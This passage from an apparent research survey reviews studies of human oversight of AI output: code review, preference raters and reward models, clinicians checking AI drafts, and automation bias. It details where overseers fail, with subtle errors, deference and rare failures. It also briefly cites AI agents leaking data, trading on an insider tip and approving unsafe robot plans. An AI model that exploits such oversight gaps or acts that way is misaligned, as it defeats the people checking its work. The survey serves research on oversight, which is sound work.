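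AI agents now write whole pull requests. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent-written changes that public GitHub projects accepted in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to 14%, the normal rate for human-written changes.

Not all of this review is independent. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if this developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

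Individual reviewers also seem to become more lenient. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code during 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise.

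The later study *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found rising approval, but not the predicted shift towards comments that took less effort to write. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and all the agents they studied in detail received updates that year. If the code was getting better, reviewers were right to approve more of it. These results are also compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, since more changes could get a review even as each review became lighter.

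Changes in pull request size do not seem to explain the trend, because the typical size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same in Yu and colleagues' data. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a negligible difference in size between agent-written and human-written changes, though Agarwal and colleagues note that other studies disagree. Projects accept agents' changes faster than people's, but this does not show how long anyone spent reading them. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as approvals rose, probably because requests spent longer in a queue.

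Eye tracking measures reading time more directly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software professionals review human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% where it was more complex, but their eye movements gave no sign that they inspected it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not score how many of them the participants found.

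Labels can also influence which code people prefer. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to choose between two AI-written fixes for a security flaw, then falsely told them that a human had written one. Some participants switched to the supposedly human fix, although most ignored the information. Suspicion of AI may therefore lead reviewers to reject good code without making them better at finding defects.

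Few studies measure how many defects people catch in AI-written code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists an early experiment in which 36% of people with an AI assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without one. The assistant's model is now long out of date, but the result shows that people working with an AI system can let even a textbook flaw through.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) comes closer to measuring a catch rate. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short program alone, produced another with a chat model and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written alone than in the code they had produced with the model, and they finished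 searching their own code 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well.

Someone reviewing an agent's pull request may know the code even less well, because they neither wrote it nor asked a model for it. The participants also knew there were errors to find, and every error altered existing code, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. Reviewers would probably miss more defects if they weren't expecting any, or if the defect was a missing check. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the silent defects in their coding agent's work.

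## Raters choosing between two AI answers

Many people who rate AI output see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, whereas a code reviewer accepts or rejects one change at a time. Developers use the raters' choices to train a reward model that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then train an AI system to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters often make the same mistake, it can therefore affect far more answers than they read.

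### From choices to scores

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a typical way of collecting comparisons. A rater wrote a prompt, received answers from two versions of the model, and had to choose one. The rater also said whether the chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (an option that included "unsure"). Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

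Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and assumes that

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B))).

People choose A 50% of the time if the scores are equal, 62% if A's score is higher by 0.5, 73% if it is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. The curve has almost the same shape as the noisy judge's, but it depends on the gap between the scores rather than an item's distance from the cutoff.

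Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the gap between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. A large gap therefore means that people reliably choose one answer over the other, though that answer may be only slightly better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

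Developers usually discard raters' judgments of how much better the chosen answer was, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A close choice then counts the same as an easy one. In 2023, Meta used these judgments to push the scores of clearly different answers further apart, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped this step because the benefit shrank as the data grew.

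### Agreement and repeatability by gap

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) measured how often a single rater agrees with a panel. For each of 100 prompts, eight to ten people read two answers and scored both from 1 to 100. The answer with the higher average score was the panel's choice. The AI model GPT-4o also scored the answers, and the researchers sorted the prompts into five bands of 20 by the gap between its scores for the two answers.

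| Gap between GPT-4o's scores | One rater matched the panel's winner |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 points | 49% |
| 3 to 5 points | 56% |
| 5 to 11 points | 59% |
| 11 to 23 points | 64% |
| 23 to 74 points | 78% |

Other raters listened to the same answers read aloud, and their match rate rose from 52% in the narrowest band to 76% in the widest. Each band had so few prompts that small differences between neighbouring bands mean little. But because the bands came from an AI model, the overall trend is not built into the method, unlike in the X-ray study, which defined subtlety by the readers' own scores.

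The panel's choice is a weak reference answer for close pairs. On a subset of 30 prompts, Broukhim and colleagues repeatedly split the readers into two random halves, and the halves picked the same winner only 54% of the time on average.

Having the same person judge a pair of answers twice rules out differences in taste between people as a cause of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

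The formula that Gordon and colleagues applied to repeat ratings of online comments can be used to estimate roughly how often a rater's verdict differs from their usual one. If every mismatch between first and second verdicts was a complete reversal, the estimate is about 15% for "much better" verdicts and about 29% for "slightly better" ones. The true rates are probably lower, because calling the answers "about the same" the second time also counted as a mismatch.

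Experts also agree less on close pairs. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank research reports written by six AI systems. Pairs of experts agreed on 73.1% of comparisons between the best and worst systems, but on only 55.3% of comparisons between the top two. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the same experts' preferences determined the systems' ranking. AI judges in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) similarly agreed least when comparing a larger and a smaller version of Qwen3.

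Raters can disagree on close pairs without preferring opposite answers, because one may see a tie where the other picks a winner. Hwang and colleagues counted such cases as disagreements between experts, and relaxing this rule raised overall agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing AI-written research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite winners 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one of them saw a tie. Many studies force raters to pick a winner, which turns some of these ties into apparent conflicts.

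Meta's 2023 results show how well reward models handle these close calls. The table gives the share of raters' choices that Meta's two reward models predicted correctly, each on its own kind of data.

| Rater's verdict | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

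The overall figures were 63.2% and 64.5%, close to those for "slightly better", so the two answers in a large share of the pairs must have been similar in quality. Both models are long out of date, but no reward model could do very well on the lower rows. If Meta's raters changed their choices as often as the participants in the memory study, a model that always predicted a rater's usual choice would correctly predict only 71% of "slightly better" verdicts.

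### Why raters split

A small gap can mean that neither answer is better. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an example in which 22 people compared two summaries of a post about a road trip and split 11 to 11. Both summaries included the writer's question of whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones. Probably neither summary was better, so more careful raters would not have found a winner.

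Raters may also have different tastes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two answers to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. A rater who wants a thorough answer and one who wants a quick answer can both be right about what suits them.

An even vote may also mean that one answer has a real flaw that raters cannot see. Suppose raters compared two versions of the balance function from the coding study, one of which ignored refunds. Most people who only skimmed the code would see little difference and might split evenly. Oversight has failed only in this case, but the vote is even in all three, so a count of votes cannot show how often raters miss flaws.

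Zhang and colleagues read disputed pairs from two datasets to find out why raters disagree. Raters had conflicting preferences on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Length was the most common reason, contributing to 38% and 44% of the disagreements they examined. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, unclear prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in an answer to 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have several causes, but most involved matters of taste or an unclear request.

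This does not show that raters rarely miss errors. When every rater misses an error, they may all agree on the wrong answer, and then the pair never enters a sample of disagreements. Even where an error did cause a disagreement, some raters may have noticed it and decided it hardly mattered.

Discussion can help separate disagreements caused by missed details from those caused by taste. Gooding and Mansoor recount an earlier project in which researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% of the easiest. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some researchers may have changed their colleagues' minds by pointing out an omission the others had missed. But people also give way to confident colleagues, so the discussions may have hidden some lasting differences in taste. When the answer itself can be tested, for example by running the refund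 code, a test avoids this problem.

### Wide preferences that are wrong

Suppose nine out of ten raters prefer a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine to a plainer answer that gives the right one. The Bradley-Terry model then puts the wrong answer 2.2 points ahead. Collecting more votes would make this estimate more precise, but the answer would still be wrong. The pair would look like one of the best in the dataset by every measure in the tables above, because the raters would agree with one another, they would probably repeat their choices three days later, and a reward model would easily predict those choices.

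In one example from the audio experiment, people preferred a flawed answer when they heard it but not when they read it. The prompt asked for a six-month story about professional wrestling. One answer told a richer story, but it broke off partway and crowned the champion after three months. Readers gave it an average of 45 points and the other answer 73. People who heard the same words gave it 90 and the other answer 73. Some listeners noticed the broken ending, but Broukhim and colleagues suggest that the faulty timeline was harder to check by ear. They picked this single example for its large difference, so it does not show how often such reversals happen.

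Readers in the same study also gave longer answers higher scores. If GPT-4o does too, it could agree strongly with the raters for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Broukhim and colleagues propose using two raters instead of three when an AI model gives the two answers very different scores. That would save money if the aim is to predict a panel's judgment, but it would not help find pairs on which the model and the panel make the same mistake.

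Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose such mistakes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to report the switch 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page showed the rival answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". The experiment shows that a rater can give a plausible reason for preferring an answer without having checked its facts. It does not show that people prefer false answers, since the participant's original choice was sound.

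Comparing preferences with correctness is a more direct test. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people made 96 comparisons and called the two answers equally good in 39 of them. In the other 57, they chose the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times and the lower-scoring one 16 times. An AI judge produced those scores, so some of the 16 conflicts may be the judge's mistakes. The results also do not show whether people were wrong mainly when their preference was slight or also when it was strong. Measuring that would require answers with known errors.

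### Whether to train on close pairs

The argument for dropping close pairs is that their labels are mostly noise. If raters split 55 to 45, a single rater's choice goes against the majority 45% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices may learn accidental features of the answers instead of what people value. Wu found that the more labels he swapped at random, the more the reward model's scores depended on an answer's length.

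Several teams have followed this argument. The Llama 3 developers removed pairs with similar answers before training their reward model, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only "much better" verdicts because the "slightly better" ones were so inconsistent. Neither choice shows how much the discarded pairs would have harmed training.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They divided a large dataset of answer pairs into three groups by the gap between the ratings that AI models had given the two answers. They then trained on 5,000 pairs from each group using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not need a separate reward model. The smaller the gap, the worse the resulting system performed. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found that pairs with small gaps made poor training data, although training on them did not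 make the system worse than it had been before.

Wrong labels seem to be especially harmful on close pairs. Wu swapped the labels on 30% of the pairs in a dataset. The reward model's signal stayed largely intact when these were the pairs with the widest gaps, but was nearly destroyed when they were the pairs with the narrowest gaps. This supports dropping close pairs if their labels are bad. But it also suggests that a reward model learns a lot from close pairs, which is a reason to keep them if someone can label them well.

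The model also learns less from choices it could already predict. Each pair changes the model in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model already gives to the rater's choice. If the model scores both answers equally, this factor is 0.5. If it already scores the chosen answer higher by 3, the factor is about 0.05, so the close pair has roughly ten times as much influence, other things being equal.

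Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used this reasoning to select the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Training on this tenth beat training on the full dataset in more than two-thirds of their comparisons. This need not contradict Pang and colleagues, who measured closeness differently. Qi and colleagues measured the gap with an AI system that had already learned from preferences. They counted negative gaps as the smallest, so they first selected pairs on which that system favoured the losing answer. People might find many of those pairs easy. The result is good evidence for training on what a model gets wrong, but much weaker evidence for training on what people find hard to judge.

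Gooding and Mansoor measured how close two summaries were by how much raters agreed on which was better, a measure more relevant to the question here. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate model. A set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate one, ahead of the set with the highest agreement. However, the test comparisons were a random sample, which probably favoured a model trained on a similar mixture.

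They also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For how well a summary picked out the important content, the correlation was 0.74 with the mixed set and 0.51 with the high-agreement set. For how faithful the summary was to the facts, it was 0.35 with the mixed set and 0.75 with the high-agreement set. Close pairs may therefore teach a model about some qualities and not others. This was one experiment on summaries in 2023, but it is a reason to check factual accuracy separately when choosing which pairs to keep.

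Another option is to keep close pairs and label them more carefully. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paired strong reports with each other because they expected pairing a strong report with an obviously weak one to teach less about fine distinctions. At least three experts judged every pair. Human reviewers and an AI checker had already removed reports with evident factual errors, so the experts could concentrate on quality.

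Pang and colleagues instead applied DPO to the clearer pairs and then trained the system to imitate the chosen answer in the 7,387 closest ones. In tests scored by AI judges, this worked better than using DPO on every pair. Imitation makes sense when both answers are good, because a system can learn from a good answer even if the other is just as good. It would not help if the chosen answer had a flaw that nobody had noticed.

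Developers can also let raters record a tie. The standard Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, and *Reward Lightning* (2026), a study of AI-made video, reports that it often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes a version in which an answer is likely to win only if its score leads by more than a set margin. With a margin of 1, two answers with equal scores would tie 46% of the time and each would win 27% of the time. If one answer led by 3, it would win 88% of the time and ties would fall to 10%. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also found benefits from including ties, but had no ties labelled by people to test on.

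How to handle a close pair depends on why it is close. If the two answers are equally good, dropping the pair or recording a tie loses little. If people's tastes differ, it is better to keep the individual votes, because a tie would hide that each answer suits some people. If one answer has a hidden flaw, a specialist or a test should settle it, because dropping the pair loses a case that could have taught the model something important. A developer could find some of these flaws by checking a sample of close pairs before discarding the rest. Filtering out close pairs would still leave in the polished wrong answers that nearly everyone prefers, because those pairs aren't close.

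## People checking AI work for errors and unsafe actions

Polished wrong answers are a problem for anyone who checks AI output, not only for raters who choose between two answers. Doctors now sign off on medical notes drafted by a language model, and other overseers decide whether an AI agent's plan is safe or its report is honest. Most of the errors they look for are definite, like a hidden defect in code, but overseers often also see the AI system's own verdict, which can be wrong.

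### Errors that read like ordinary text

A trial at a children's emergency department gives some of the most direct support for the claim that overseers catch flagrant errors and miss subtle ones. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive either a standard template-based discharge summary or one that a language model drafted and a doctor checked. The analysis included 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts, and doctors edited 48 of those drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements (82%) that the model had added without support in the child's record, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations (27%) that it had expanded wrongly.

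A doctor who has just treated a child would probably notice if the AI added a symptom the child never had. But if the AI expands an abbreviation wrongly, the result is a real medical term in a plausible place, and the doctor would have to check the original note to see the mistake.

If the 44 errors were independent, the gap is probably too wide to be due to chance. They may not have been, because a model that misreads an abbreviation once may misread it in every draft. It would also be circular to call the invented statements obvious because doctors caught most of them. The X-ray study has the same problem, since it graded infections by the readers' own scores. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, so the errors that got through were not severe.

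People may miss such errors partly because they take fluent writing as a sign of correct content. This is reasonable with human writers, since those who write carefully often check their facts carefully too. But a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which well-written but fabricated research abstracts convinced acute care physicians. To show that the prose misled them, a study would also have to present the same fabrications in clumsy writing, because even a suspicious reader can seldom tell from an abstract alone that its data do not exist.

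There is little direct evidence that fluent language makes people trust AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, calls the idea plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

### Major errors in translation and treatment

Translation experts miss many errors even when finding errors is their only task. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English–Russian translations and rate each error's severity on a five-point scale. Three experts worked separately on each translation. On average, an expert found 46.8% of the errors another expert had marked, and 65.3% of those the other had rated as major (4 or 5).

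Experts found major errors more often than errors in general, but they still missed about a third of the major ones. They also disagreed about severity. When one expert rated an error as major, another expert had also rated it major 65.3% of the time. Otherwise, the other expert had rated it lower or had not marked it.

These figures measure agreement, so they understate the catch rate if some marks were false alarms and overstate it if the experts tend to miss the same errors.

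Training made a large difference. People with good English but no training in translation found 55.7% of the major errors when checking two translations of a text side by side, and 49.8% when checking one at a time. Annotators from a public translation contest found 26.6%. The best AI evaluator, which combines the marks of three models, found 82.0%. Marking more text doesn't fully explain this result, because 45.8% of the evaluator's marks matched an expert's, compared with 44.3% of another expert's.

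In medicine, an overseer who checks only the final diagnosis can also miss serious errors. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases stage by stage and examined what AI systems recommended at each point. Among the runs on one hospital's records that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Most of the failures were urgent actions that the AI left out or diagnoses that it settled on too early. Omitted treatments, like missing checks in code, are hard to notice because nothing on the page shows them.

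An AI judge and the clinicians also differed more on harm than on any other quality, so a developer who uses an AI judge to rank errors by severity would be relying on the ratings that match clinicians' least.

Chen and colleagues cite a real deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations (58%) reached the final clinical record. This is evidence that doctors do not reliably stop the errors that matter most. However, the figure concerns how severe the errors were, not whether they were subtle or flagrant.

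Catching an error does not always make the patient safe. When Chen and colleagues only rejected an AI system's first error and told it to reconsider, it resolved 24.8% of the errors. When they also stated the problem, the right action and the reason, it resolved 73.6%. However, the revised plan contained new and potentially unsafe elements after 30.2% of these detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections, so someone would also have to check the revised plan.

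### Judging what an AI system did

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included judging whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, judging whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and answering factual questions.

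The researchers reviewed more than forty existing tests and kept those that resembled real oversight work, had reference answers that were at least 90% accurate, and were hard enough that a trial AI model scored below 70%. The last rule excluded a test of finding hidden backdoors in code, on which the model scored 95.8%. The remaining items are harder for AI than a random sample of its work would be, so the results don't measure how often people miss errors in everyday use.

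Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Without help, committees were right on 62.5% of items, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the items the researchers held back for testing, committees correctly judged 85% of the household tasks but only 47% of the possibly deceptive messages, which is no better than chance.

This pattern would fit the claim if household dangers are more obvious than lies. But Shi and colleagues did not grade the items by difficulty or report accuracy by how confident the raters were. The closest evidence comes from one dataset, in which raters guessed which of two replies a user had preferred. People did better relative to Sonnet when the replies were nearly identical. When people and Sonnet disagreed on those pairs, people were right 42 times and Sonnet 25 times, compared with 28 and 75 times on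 the other pairs. However, the reference answer was a single user's preference, and the raters did not see the earlier conversation.

Committees were right on only 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 76% of the items it got right (inferred from their overall score).

Mistakes in the reference answers explain part of this. If 5% of those answers were wrong, Sonnet would be marked wrong for a correct answer on roughly 3% of items, or about a tenth of the errors counted against it. A committee that gave the same correct answer would be marked wrong too. Shi and colleagues found one such case, in which raters seemed to have trusted the AI too much when they called an agent's behaviour suspicious, but the transcript showed that the agent had leaked data.

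### Seeing the AI's answer first

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of AI help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table shows committee accuracy on the test items.

| What people judged | No help | Candidate answers | Smaller questions |
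|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a robot should do a household task | 85% | 83% | 84% |
| Answers to factual questions | 80% | 53% | 77% |
| Statements about different cultures | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| Whether an agent was secretly doing harm | 61% | 66% | 72% |
| Whether a message was deceptive | 47% | 42% | 48% |
| Which reply a user preferred | 46% | 50% | 45% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 40% | 42% | 48% |
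| When to treat groups of people differently | 38% | 69% | 72% |

Help made a big difference on a few tasks but little on most. Across all 3,957 items, accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions.

These averages changed little because accuracy fell on items that the models got wrong and rose on items that they got right. With the candidate answers, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 percentage points on items that it got right. With the smaller questions, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 percentage points on items that it got right.

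A simple model of deference explains most of this. Let *q* be the unaided committee's accuracy on items the AI gets wrong, and *r* its accuracy on items the AI gets right. Suppose that with help, the committee replaces its own answer with the AI's in a share *d* of the cases where the two differ. The accuracies then become

*q*(1 − *d*) and *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*.

For the candidate answers, the fall on the first group of items implies a *d* of about 44%, and the rise on the second implies about 31%. For the smaller questions, the corresponding values are 40% and 52%. Committees deferring to the AI in a third to a half of their disagreements with it would roughly account for all four changes. When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, deference hardly affects the overall score, but it removes many of the corrections the person was there to make.

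Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. They ran the three conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that people were randomly assigned to them. The model answers they scored were also not exactly the advice that raters saw, and on two datasets the scored models could search the web while the assistants could not. Still, less able raters would probably have done worse whether the AI was right or wrong, whereas the aided groups did worse only where it was wrong.

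Some flagrant failures also got through. When the robot's instructions spelled out an unsafe plan in detail, unaided committees approved it about 10% of the time. The rate rose to about 19% for committees given candidate answers and 15% for those given smaller questions. With this help, committees also judged safe plans more accurately, which suggests that it made people more willing to approve both safe and unsafe plans.

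Having the right answer on the screen did little to prevent deference. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate chose the right one in the deception task, and 16% did in the task about preferred replies. Raters could not see which candidate Sonnet favoured, so they were not simply following a ranking. They may have found Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer more convincing, or made the same mistake themselves.

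In one example, a trading agent bought shares after an insider's tip and then told its manager about the tip. Three unaided raters correctly said the message was not deceptive. Three others saw an argument that the message hid the real reason for the trade, and all of them called it deceptive, though with less average confidence than the unaided raters. People seem able to doubt an AI's answer and still adopt it.

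The smaller questions were meant to keep people involved, but Gemini filled in 96% of the answers on the items about different cultures. It left nothing blank in 86.5% of those sessions, and raters mostly reviewed its work.

Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's advice automation bias, and it does not depend on fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Each suggestion was only a category, with no written explanation. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

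Part of the fall reflects the loss of helpful advice, because the baseline is reading with correct suggestions rather than unaided reading. But the least experienced radiologists seem unlikely to have scored under 20% on their own.

Warnings and explanations do not reliably stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound practitioners, cites a study in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports another study, in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

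People may defer to AI most on difficult items, which would support the claim. The ultrasound review also mentions a pathology assistant that improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. Earlier work that Shi and colleagues summarise found that people relied too much on an AI's answers on the items where its confidence was lowest. In another study they cite, people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had gathered but not its verdict, which suggests a possible remedy.

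### An AI system that was always wrong

Overseers may miss a single wrong recommendation, but they should eventually notice if a system keeps making them. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system described to them as 96% accurate. The researchers had actually set its recommendations by hand, so that they were correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording.

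The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so the doctors accepted 42% of its wrong answers there.

The recordings themselves do not explain the decline. Half of the doctors had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks. The researchers had also chosen recordings of similar difficulty for each block. In the last three blocks, doctors with the AI's help did worse than doctors without it, so they accepted some errors they could have caught alone.

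Schlicker and colleagues did not grade the individual errors by subtlety, and a faint heart murmur is easy to miss. The system's overall failure was much more obvious. If their errors were independent, a doctor who judges 75% of recordings correctly would disagree with a 96% accurate system on about three recordings in a block of ten, on average, and with a system that is always wrong on seven or eight.

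Yet after the experiment only 12.5% of the doctors mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, the figure rose to 37.5%. A doctor who thinks about one patient at a time may never count their disagreements with the system. The doctors' confidence in their first answers also fell, even though those answers were no less accurate, which suggests that they blamed themselves for some of the disagreements.

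Having doctors answer before seeing the recommendation, a common suggestion for preventing automation bias, did not help here. In the last block, doctors who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, this is only weak evidence that answering first does harm. The doctors' experience made no difference either, unlike in the mammogram experiment.

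The decline occurred within one sitting in the experiment, but it might take months in a hospital, where doctors would have more information about each patient and less time. Someone monitoring many doctors' results could notice such a decline more easily, for example by tracking how often the doctors disagree with the system.

### Choosing between the person and the AI

People and AI systems make partly different mistakes, so one way to use both is to collect their answers separately and choose between them. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, while Sonnet was right and the committees wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right on 78.0% of items, well above the committees or Sonnet alone.

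The researchers tried to automate this choice, mainly by comparing how confident each side was. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairs of people and models. Even when they picked the rule that worked best on the test items for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than when they always used the more accurate side. Some combinations did better, including Sonnet with unaided committees, where the best rule raised accuracy over all test items from 67.0% to 68.0%. A perfect choice would have reached 79.1%.

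The rules failed because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. If we pick one correct and one incorrect answer from Sonnet, the correct one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time. For committees, where confidence is the share of members who agreed, the figure is 64%, compared with 50% by chance. The AI's uncertainty also didn't show where people had the advantage. When Sonnet's repeated answers to a question varied, people won most of the disagreements about different cultures but lost most of those about reasoning puzzles.

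The missed corrections were concentrated in the tasks closest to safety. Shi and colleagues compared three rules for deciding whether to ask a person or the AI. One was based on how consistently each answered, and in the other two a language model read the question and decided. All three missed about 59% of the corrections that people could have made on unsafe actions and deception, but only 3% to 4% on the other tasks.

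On 39 unsafe household tasks, the committee unanimously and correctly said that the robot should refuse, while Sonnet said in all five answers that the robot should go ahead. The first rule settled ties in the AI's favour, so it discarded the committee's verdict. A system that consults people only when the AI seems unsure would not have sent them these tasks.

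## Scalable oversight when people judge only the easy cases well

As AI systems improve, their remaining failures may be mostly the kind people are worst at catching. Suppose an older system produces 10,000 outputs, including 800 flagrant failures and 200 subtle ones. Overseers catch 95% of the flagrant failures and 40% of the subtle ones. A better system makes 100 flagrant failures and 150 subtle ones in the same number of outputs, and overseers catch the same share of each kind.

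| | Older system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Flagrant failures caught | 760 of 800 | 95 of 100 |
| Subtle failures caught | 80 of 200 | 60 of 150 |
| Overall catch rate | 84% | 62% |
| Failures missed | 160 | 95 |
| Subtle failures as a share of the misses | 75% | 95% |

The overall catch rate falls by 22 percentage points, though the overseers are no worse at their job. A developer who tracked only that figure might retrain them for no reason. The separate catch rates for flagrant and subtle failures measure the overseers' skill, while the number of misses is the number of failures that reach users. If the overseers raise no false alarms, 1.0% of the better system's approved outputs are failures, down from 1.7%.

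The remaining misses can do more harm than the old ones did. If people give the better system 1.7 times as much work, the number of misses returns to 160. Total harm also returns to its old level if the average miss becomes 1.7 times as harmful, which could happen if people let a more reliable system handle payments or prescriptions. The next person to use the output will probably notice a flagrant failure that the overseer missed, but a subtle one might go unnoticed for months.

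The assumption that catch rates stay the same is also optimistic. Failures fall from one output in ten to one in forty, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rare.

### What training does with wrong verdicts

When developers train the next system on overseers' verdicts, the damage from wrong verdicts depends on whether the mistakes are random or consistent.

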